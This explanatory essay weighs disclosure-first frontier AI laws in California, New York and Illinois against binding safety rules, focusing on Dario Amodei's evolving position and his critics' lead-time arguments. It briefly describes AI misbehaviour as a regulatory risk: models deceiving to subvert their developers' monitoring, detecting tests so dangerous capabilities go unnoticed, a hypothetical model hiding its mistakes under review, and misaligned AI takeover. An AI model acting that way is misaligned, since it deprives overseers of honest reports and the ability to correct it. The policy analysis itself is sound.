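# Is transparency-first AI regulation too slow? The dispute over when AI risks are certain enough for binding rules

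## What transparency laws require and how the dispute over timing began

Transparency laws require AI developers to disclose their safety plans, test results or serious incidents, without setting the level of safety they must reach. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many supporters want legislatures to start with disclosure and add binding safety rules once evidence shows which risks are real. Binding safety rules regulate conduct directly, for example by requiring outside testing or safeguards, or by letting the government block a release. Critics of this policy, known as transparency-first regulation, think the dangers will arrive before binding rules are in place.

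The disagreement was sharpest in early 2026, over Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) was covering by 27 January. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which supported the California and New York laws and helped to craft them. He proposed starting with transparency legislation, then passing narrowly focused laws "over the coming years" if more specific evidence of risks emerged. Truly strong evidence would call for proportionately strong rules. He also wrote that "powerful AI" could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be much further away. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running as millions of copies.

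If the technology might be one or two years away, laws that follow over the coming years might come after it. Amodei addressed this criticism in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, published on 13 February 2026. He named no critics but said some people had called the plan too slow because, in his paraphrase, "the dangers of AI will come too soon".

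He replied that the previous six months "and maybe the next few months" were for transparency. After that, if the risks emerged and people became more certain of them, which might happen "as soon as later this year", lawmakers would need to "act very fast" in the areas where the risk had appeared. He had already given Patel an example. If AI-assisted bioterrorism turned out to be a serious threat, a law could force developers to run classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. He would put that requirement in a federal standard, or in a state one if the federal government would not act. He granted that the legislative process is "normally not nimble" and said he had written the essay partly to give policymakers some hope of moving faster than usual.

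The timescale was years in the essay and months in the reply a few weeks later. In both, the second step depended on evidence. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for binding regulation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### A duty to disclose and a duty to be safe

Calder AI is an invented developer, big enough for California's law to apply in full. Its safety plan says that before each release two employees will spend an afternoon asking the model about pathogens. The company will hold the model back only if it produces a complete, working protocol for a weapon. The main safeguard is a line in the terms of service forbidding weapons work. Any biosecurity specialist would call this a poor plan. Calder publishes it and runs the test as described. The model passes, and the company summarises the result accurately and releases the model.

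Calder has probably done everything a disclosure law demands. The law requires it to cover a list of topics in its plan, follow the plan, and not mislead anyone about the risks or its own compliance. It doesn't set a standard for how good the plan has to be, but it does let customers, journalists and legislators read the plan and see that it is poor.

Under a duty to be safe, Calder's legal trouble would start with that afternoon of questions. A regulator or court could examine whether the release was unreasonably dangerous, and following its own plan would not settle the matter for Calder. If Calder instead published a rigorous plan, skipped one of the promised tests, and released a model that turned out to be harmless, it would have broken the transparency law without creating the danger that a safety duty exists to prevent.

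The two duties partly overlap. All three states require the largest developers to "comply with" their published plans, so a company's promises become enforceable once it publishes them. This is a legal duty about conduct, but the developer chooses its content. California's legislators acknowledged the limits of this approach in their findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), where they stated an intent to create more transparency and added that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

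New York nearly enacted limits on which frontier models developers could deploy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. This version required "appropriate safeguards" and barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by an AI model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

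Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment that followed in March 2026 replaced the article with one modelled on California's law, removing the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and cutting the maximum fines by 90%.

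### What the three statutes contain

California also tried a stricter bill first, SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. The following month Senator Scott Wiener, who was behind SB 1047, rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow that advice. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the new requirements as writing into law voluntary commitments that the leading developers had already made. Newsom signed the bill, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation.

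New York's amended act and Illinois's SB 315 borrow most of California's wording. All three define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They place heavier duties on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

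A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the formal name for the safety plan. It has to address ten topics. Among them are:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, and the mitigations it then applies;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- its protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft;
- the risks from using the model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

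The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months by default.

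These laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The last of these overlaps with what researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' or operators' intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse.

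Developers must report only a narrow class of incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts, even if the only harm is property damage. Deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring is the only category that requires no actual harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

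The states differ mainly on deadlines, fines and dates.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
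| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and the amended text on the New York State Senate's website. The amended text also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can write implementing rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York's disclosure duties could grow without a new statute.

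Illinois went further than California and New York on verification by requiring a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as a significant step beyond their laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially met the act's disclosure requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. An auditor visiting Calder in 2028 would check that the afternoon of questions took place, but the auditor's statutory task does not include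 judging whether an afternoon is enough.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. The incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the public instead gets an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary. California must produce these summaries from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028, while Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029. California's law is the only one of the three in force throughout 2026, so anything disclosed under these laws so far comes from California's.

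Congress could still preempt all of this, meaning that a federal law would override state laws on the same subject. California's act expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In the February interview, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation that included no federal rules to replace the state ones, but told Patel he would support a single federal standard that states could not depart from.

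### The evidence dilemma

The dispute over timing arises from what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that AI systems are gaining capability quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, recommends no particular policy.

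Evidence about AI risks can be inconclusive. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would help, either. The companies were trying to measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from using an AI model. For systems that work on their own, a common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

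A careful decision-maker might think action is justified well before the evidence is legible, meaning clear enough to persuade lawmakers and the public. When Amodei spoke of acting once "we're more certain", he did not say which standard he meant, and a long time could pass between meeting the first and the second.

Lead time is the period between people accepting the evidence of a risk and a rule against it taking effect. It includes drafting, passage, and the months that companies and agencies need to prepare. Even without the time spent on drafting, it can be long. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the amended duties begin about eighteen months later. Lawmakers can do some of the work in advance by writing a trigger into a rule, so that a stricter duty takes effect when a condition is met, such as a model reaching a measured capability. None of the three statutes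 contains such a trigger, and the capability thresholds they mention are set by developers for themselves.

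## The case for disclosure first and binding rules once the risks are clear

People may correctly predict that AI will become dangerous without knowing, a few years ahead, which test would detect the danger or which safeguard would stop it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic was in this position in 2023 and 2024. The company thought future models might help someone build a biological weapon, or might misbehave on their own in ways that threatened humanity. It was much less sure what form these risks would take, how to test for them and how to reduce them. He connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily.

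Suppose a legislature had ordered Calder AI, the invented developer from the previous section, in 2024 to give every new model a long written exam on pathogens. Two years later, the models might pass so easily that the results were useless, but Calder would still have to run the exam, document it and defend the paperwork. If the more urgent danger turned out to be the models' skill at hacking, the law would not address it, and the staff who might have worked on it would be busy with the exam.

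Legislators can pass a disclosure law without guessing correctly which dangers will appear. Complying is also fairly cheap, since a serious developer already does most of the work of writing plans and running tests. If models start to show a dangerous ability, the published results should reveal which ability it is and roughly how far it goes. Lawmakers can then write a rule for that ability alone, and the evidence lets them justify making it strict. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei added that the search for evidence has to be honest enough to find a lack of danger too, in which case lawmakers would not impose the strict rule.

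He thought the risk from biological weapons was nearly clear enough to justify binding rules. Anthropic had been running classifiers against weapons-related outputs since mid-2025, and on some models they accounted for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. No company was obliged to keep paying for classifiers, so each had a financial reason to drop them. The law he later suggested to Patel would require one safeguard, with a known cost, against one danger. It would have been hard to write in 2023, before Anthropic had a working classifier to measure.

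### What Anthropic learned from its own rules

Amodei's evidence for all this comes from his own company. Anthropic follows a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed commitments that ties stricter safeguards to what its models can do. In a footnote to the June essay, he writes that if the company gives itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, requirements that hardly matter are very likely to end up "consuming 95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks turn out not to have been on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen multiple times.

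The 95% figure seems to be more an illustration than a measurement. Amodei doesn't say which requirements wasted the effort or which risks the list missed, and he runs a company that the rules would bind. Anthropic was a little more specific in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting and refining the policy, but first applying it to a product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". I see no reason to doubt this, and it arguably strengthens his case.

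 If the people who build the models struggle to write a good list for themselves, a legislature with less information will probably do worse.

Anthropic could at least fix its list. A company can rewrite its own policy as soon as its leaders agree, and the July letter describes such policies as "wet clay". To correct a statute, someone has to draft a new bill, get it through both chambers and persuade a governor to sign it. Until then, a company that thinks a legal requirement is pointless must obey it or risk a fine. But the flexibility of company policies is an advantage only if companies revise them in the right direction. They can also loosen a rule that was working, which is Amodei's worry about classifiers.

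### The fear of backlash

In January Amodei also warned that overly prescriptive laws could amount to "safety theater", wasting time on tests that make nobody safer, and that the resulting backlash would discredit safety legislation in general. He thought something like this had already happened. By his account, some of the least sensible people worried about AI became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and by 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities. He added that a law also binds people who don't believe in the danger, and that they might be right.

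Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, largely agreed. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, gives the example of legislators in Utah and Washington who want companion chatbots to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. Users may learn to ignore the reminders. He would like more laws to include sunset clauses, which make them expire unless legislators renew them, and to fund data collection on whether they work. Both measures would make laws somewhat easier to correct.

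The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Amodei's account of the backlash. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he attributes it mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, helped by the passage of time without a disaster. If he is right, asking for less would earn little goodwill, because the opponents would fight almost any regulation.

### SB 1047 as a test case

California's SB 1047 is the best test of these arguments because Anthropic commented on it in detail while it was still changing. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with costly modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability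 to shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent that. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Critical harm covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
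- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Developers would have needed a yearly outside audit from January 2026 and would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

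Anthropic's first letter addressed a stricter draft of the bill. As of July 2024, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe and created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance. The state could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic said it would commit to supporting the bill only if the legislature made all of its proposed amendments. Under these, companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but could choose its contents. Short of an imminent catastrophe, the state would enforce only those duties. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic also asked to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, which SB 53 later adopted.

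The legislature adopted many of these changes, including removing the Frontier Model Division. In Anthropic's second letter, in August 2024, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He said he was not certain of this, and he didn't ask Newsom to sign the bill.

Amodei also wrote in that letter that disclosure would not be enough, because companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. This is Calder's situation. Amodei wanted "harder incentives" as well, such as liability for catastrophes or regulation through insurance. He expected the potential for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years, and thought prescriptive rules might make sense in perhaps two to three. Liability would have offered some protection before such rules arrived. The state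 laws passed since then require disclosure but mostly leave out the harder incentives. The policy Amodei defended in early 2026 therefore required less than he had called essential in 2024.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He thought it might miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, giving the public a false sense of security, while holding large models to strict standards even for basic functions. This is a version of the argument from uncertainty, since Newsom feared that the state would regulate the wrong thing. Yet SB 53, which he signed, also selects models by the computing used to train them. It differs from the vetoed bill more in what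 it requires of developers. After the veto, Senator Wiener complained in a post quoted by Legal Dive that companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Mowshowitz had this bill in mind when he criticised Amodei's January essay. He agreed that surgical intervention is almost always wise if it is big enough to do the job, but wrote that Anthropic had used that argument against "remarkably surgical interventions, including SB 1047". Considerable evidence supports him. As Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stressed, the bill's requirements for developers applied only to those who spent at least $100 million on training, and its standard of reasonable care is the default in common law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had called even the June draft "not onerous", partly because its risk assessments resembled procedures that developers already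 claimed to follow. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it contrasted that bill with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", an odd description of SB 1047, whose final text left companies to write their own safety plans.

The best reply is that a bill covering few companies can still impose broad requirements on them. SB 1047 would have applied to only a handful of companies, but it would have required them to guard against any sufficiently grave harm without specifying how, and the attorney general could have sought an injunction before any harm occurred. A surgical rule, in Amodei's sense, specifies both a danger and a remedy. Most of Anthropic's objections were also to the July draft, and after the legislature addressed many of them, Amodei told the governor that the bill was probably worth having.

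This reply is a reasonably good defense of Anthropic's conduct but a weaker defense of the argument from uncertainty, because Amodei's bad experience was with a fixed list of requirements, which a duty of reasonable care doesn't have. Under such a duty, a company must do what a careful developer would do given what people know at the time, so the requirements change as knowledge improves. The drawback is that a company can't be sure in advance what the duty requires, and courts and auditors who know less than the company may decide afterwards. That is a different problem from spending 95% of the effort on the wrong tests.

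The fate of SB 1047 also complicates the argument about backlash. Legislators cut a great deal from the bill to reduce the opposition, but Newsom vetoed it anyway, mainly for a reason the cuts had not addressed. SB 53, which required much less, became law. One state's experience isn't enough to show whether modest requirements succeed because they avoid a backlash or simply because they cost the industry less.

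### Laws designed to produce evidence

The experts Newsom turned to after the veto gave the case for disclosure its academic form. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, separate risks with established evidence of harm, such as scams and biased outputs, from those where the evidence is growing but unclear. They put AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the unclear group. Experts interpret the evidence on these so differently that some think the dangers are decades away and others think society-wide harm could come within months. Given this, Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning laws that help to produce the evidence that later laws will need. They propose several sources:

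- Developers publish information about their safety practices and testing, which lets outsiders compare companies.
- Independent researchers get a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models without the developer's control.
- Whistleblower protections cover employees who know something that their company has not disclosed.
- A reporting system collects harms that appear after release, and regulators check whether existing law already covers them.

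Only the first of these relies on companies to describe themselves. The authors want the others partly because of how companies in other industries have handled evidence of harm. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and oil companies documented climate risks internally while misrepresenting them in public. The authors don't claim that AI companies have the same motives, but they conclude that governments should use industry's expertise and have someone else verify its claims.

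The California Report on Frontier AI Policy offers a small example of how disclosure can help. After the draft was published in March 2025, OpenAI reported in April that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, and Anthropic reported in May that it had added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The final report, published in June, cited both disclosures and concluded that the evidence had grown since the draft. The companies had published these findings before any of the state disclosure laws existed.

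Bommasani and colleagues make a strong case for disclosure now, but hardly any case for delaying other measures. They count simulations, adversarial testing, historical comparison and theoretical reasoning as evidence, alongside observed harm. For example, they point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. On that view, lawmakers could have enough evidence for a binding rule before anyone has been hurt. They also warn that early design choices are hard to undo and that opportunities to make policy can be brief. They take no position on any particular bill, and describe gathering evidence as complementary to other measures.

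The approach has support beyond the California group. Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including the three researchers who led the California report, argued for it in a 2025 *Science* article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites that article.

### Amodei declares the condition met

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's summary of its policy proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), the model had found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He believed that biological risks might follow soon and that serious risks from AI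 acting autonomously might come soon after.

This partly bears out his claim that the form of a risk is hard to foresee. In January he had called biology "by far" his greatest worry among the ways people might misuse AI for destruction, and had given cyberattacks only a brief mention. Five months later, cyber risk was the one he could demonstrate. But he did not limit his proposals to it. He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, as his model and proposed rules for four areas of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The proposals were:

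- **Testing.** A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold in all four areas. This could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- **A power to block.** The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
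- **Security.** Developers would have to protect their model weights to a strong standard, and should regularly test their own defences.
- **Incident reports.** Developers would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

The accompanying framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Civil penalties would depend on the company's global revenue. Anthropic's summary is weaker on testing than Amodei's essay. It calls for an independent evaluator to review the developer's own evaluations and risk reports, but doesn't clearly require the evaluator to run any tests.

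Much of this resembles SB 1047, which also named biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting without oversight, required outside audits, and prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases. So legislators had already identified most of the broad dangers in 2024. The wait was worthwhile only if developers and governments used it to learn how to test for these dangers and reduce them. Amodei says in the June essay that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, but he doesn't compare it with his new proposals.

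In *AI #173* (2026), Mowshowitz called the proposals useful but far from sufficient. He objected most to their failure to cover models that a company builds and uses internally without releasing them, a risk that the state disclosure laws do address. He also doubted that legal safeguards could stop a government from using a blocking power arbitrarily. Soon after the essay appeared, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Claude Fable 5, with about 90 minutes' notice.

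Amodei conceded that the policy he had supported was late. He welcomed policymakers' growing willingness to act, but worried that their early steps were "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress". He gave a second reason for starting with disclosure. Measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls were "not enough", he wrote, but had "felt like all that was possible", because most policymakers could not yet see why AI needed more than a hands-off approach. These political limits explain why Anthropic asked for so little, but unlike uncertainty about the risks, they are no reason to think stricter rules would have been a mistake.

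He still wanted the next step to follow the same order, with disclosure first and binding rules once the risks were clear. He thought AI systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, "perhaps relatively soon", and might then need more aggressive regulation, but he did not think lawmakers should write those rules yet.

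## The case that waiting for evidence leaves too little time

Amodei advises lawmakers to wait before writing the strictest rules, which assumes that they will still have time to write them later. His critics doubt this. Some of their reasons concern timing. Others, about what should count as evidence or how a weak law affects the chances of passing a strong one, would hold even if AI progressed slowly.

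### The arithmetic of lead time

Suppose lawmakers accept the evidence of a danger after *e* months, take *p* months to draft and pass a rule against it, and give companies and regulators *r* months to prepare. The rule can prevent a harm that would arrive in month *h* only if

*e* + *p* + *r* < *h*.

Supporters of disclosure laws hope to reduce *e*, since published test results should reveal a danger sooner. The laws don't directly reduce *p* or *r*, which together make up the lead time. Amodei concedes that *p* can be large. He wrote in June 2026 that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in "the several years that it can take Congress to act".

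Meanwhile, AI models are improving quickly on METR's measure of their time horizon, the length of task they complete in half of their attempts. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/3.6) over a lead time of *L* months.

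| Lead time | Growth in time horizon | Time horizon when lawmakers must accept the evidence, for a danger that begins at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 3-fold | about 50 hours |
| 12 months | about 10-fold | about 16 hours |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 5 hours |
| 24 months | about 100-fold | about 1.6 hours |

The last column is for a hypothetical danger that first appears when models can do a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours. With a two-year lead time, lawmakers would have to accept the evidence when the best models could do only about an hour and a half of such work, and most lawmakers would probably think the danger was remote.

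California's SB 53 took effect about six months after Senator Wiener rewrote it, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect about eighteen months after it was first passed. Both are disclosure laws, and Wiener had an expert report to work from. A rule that requires outside testing would probably take longer, because someone has to design the tests and hire people to run them.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. METR treats the time a skilled person needs for each task as exactly known, although some of those times come from only a few attempts, or from estimates where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redid the calculation with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a year's growth would be somewhere between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons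 themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

But task length measures skill at certain kinds of work, mostly software work, rather than danger. A model that can work ten times as long may be no better at helping someone grow a virus, which takes laboratory skill and materials, while a slightly better model may be the first that can break into a system that kept all the earlier ones out. Most misuse also needs a person who wants to do harm. In January Amodei wrote that he would bet against biological attacks happening the instant they became widely possible, though he thought the risk would add up over a few years. So *h* may fall well after the month models become capable enough.

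Models also do worse on work that takes judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If horizons on real work follow Naam's numbers, they would grow much less than tenfold during a year of lead time.

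The table therefore indicates how dated the evidence behind a law may be by the time the law takes effect, not when a danger will arrive. Dated evidence is a problem for the critics too. If they persuaded a legislature to pass a detailed rule today, with a year to prepare, companies would first apply it to models with perhaps ten times the time horizon of the ones its drafters knew. Amodei's complaint about fixed lists of requirements would apply to that rule as well. A long lead time is a good reason to start early on whatever any rule would need, such as an agency with staff who can run tests, but a weaker reason to decide now what those tests must be.

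### Powerful AI in one or two years, laws over the coming years

The simplest complaint about Amodei's January essay is that its timelines conflict, because he envisions legislation over the coming years but powerful AI in one to two years. He also thought AI systems might be building their successors on their own within that time.

In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Harlan Stewart, who writes about AI risk, similarly objected that the AI industry predicts superhuman minds within years while suggesting that this leaves enough time for trial and error. He was writing about attempts to make AI systems safe, but Amodei's approach to legislation is also a kind of trial and error, in which developers disclose information and lawmakers respond to what turns up.

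The January 2026 forecast of "one to two years" gives a window from January 2027 to January 2028. In February, Amodei told Patel that people might be certain enough of the risks later in the year. If that meant October, a law that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in about April 2027, a few months into the window. A law as slow as the RAISE Act would take effect in about April 2028, after the window had closed. Amodei judged the evidence sufficient in June, which brings both dates forward by four months. The fast law would then take effect just before the window opened, and the slow one shortly before it closed. On his own forecast, the plan had some chance of working, but it left almost no room for a governor's veto or a stalled bill.

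Amodei gave powerful AI only "a decent chance" of arriving within one to two years, and a very strong chance of arriving within the next few. Someone that unsure needs a plan that works tolerably well in both cases, and a plan spread over several years suits the slower one. But a decent chance of the faster case is too high to ignore. In the January essay, he says little about what lawmakers should do differently if it happens, beyond promising that truly strong evidence would call for strong rules.

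The objection does not depend on progress being as fast as Amodei seemed to expect. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to the essay by putting the chance of powerful AI at around 25% within three years and 50% within eight. Mowshowitz put it at less than 10% by the end of 2027. Although both expected slower progress, they still wanted more action sooner. Mowshowitz agreed that transparency was a fine place to start, but he thought it would probably make sense soon to legally require developers to build various defences into frontier systems.

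If a plan takes three years to produce binding rules, and the danger arrives together with powerful AI, then by Greenblatt's estimates the plan has about a one-in-four chance of being too late. Greenblatt also put the chance that misaligned AI systems eventually take over at around 40%. For someone who thinks the outcome could be that bad, a one-in-four chance of being late is a very large risk to take for better-designed rules, but someone who thinks the worst case is a run of expensive cyberattacks might reasonably accept it. Much of the disagreement about timing seems to come from this difference over stakes, which better forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive would not remove.

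### How much proof a law should need

Greenblatt's more original point was that people who talk about "evidence" should distinguish "legible evidence that will cause action" from what reasonable actors would do.

Suppose researchers at Calder AI, the invented developer, find that a new model hides its mistakes when it appears to be under review. They have forty transcripts and can't quite rule out another explanation. A careful official might decide that Calder should keep the model away from sensitive work until someone knows more. No legislature will pass a law on that evidence, but one might a year later, after a model has done the same thing at a bank and lost customers' money.

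Greenblatt complained that Amodei had not separated what a reasonable government should do from what Amodei thought possible with so little political will. He guessed that Amodei would favour very strong government action, without further evidence of risk, if the will existed. In his June essay, Amodei gave political limits as one reason for starting with disclosure, which partly supports Greenblatt's view. But Amodei also wrote that the right policies would have been difficult to design "even if there had been the will to act".

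Supporters of regulation should ask for as much as they can get if the obstacle to binding rules is political, and try to make the evidence easier to understand. But if early rules would be bad, asking for more is a mistake even when legislators are willing. In January Amodei did not distinguish between these two reasons for waiting, which made it hard to tell what would have changed his mind.

Stewart's sharper charge was that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. He pointed to a passage in the company's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023. *Core Views* describes three scenarios, ranging from an optimistic one, in which existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, to a pessimistic one, in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people and so nobody should develop or deploy one. Signs of the pessimistic case might be sudden and hard to spot, so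 Anthropic said it should always assume it might be in that case "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". In January 2026, Amodei instead treated a lack of evidence as a reason to hold back, writing that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

The comparison is a little unfair, because a person can consistently hold themselves to a stricter standard than they would write into law. The 2023 passage is about what Anthropic should assume in its own work, while the 2026 passage is about what governments should force on everyone. Amodei made this distinction himself, saying that a credible risk was enough for Anthropic to bear significant costs, but that a law also binds people who doubt the risk.

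That answers the charge of inconsistency, but Anthropic also warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI systems exist. If this is true, it applies to legislatures as much as to companies, and a policy of waiting for strong evidence fails in the scenario where failure would be worst. Amodei could reply that he no longer believes it, or that he thinks the pessimistic case is very unlikely. He did write that people who argue disaster is inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof". But the critics' case requires only a reasonable chance that the warning signs will come late.

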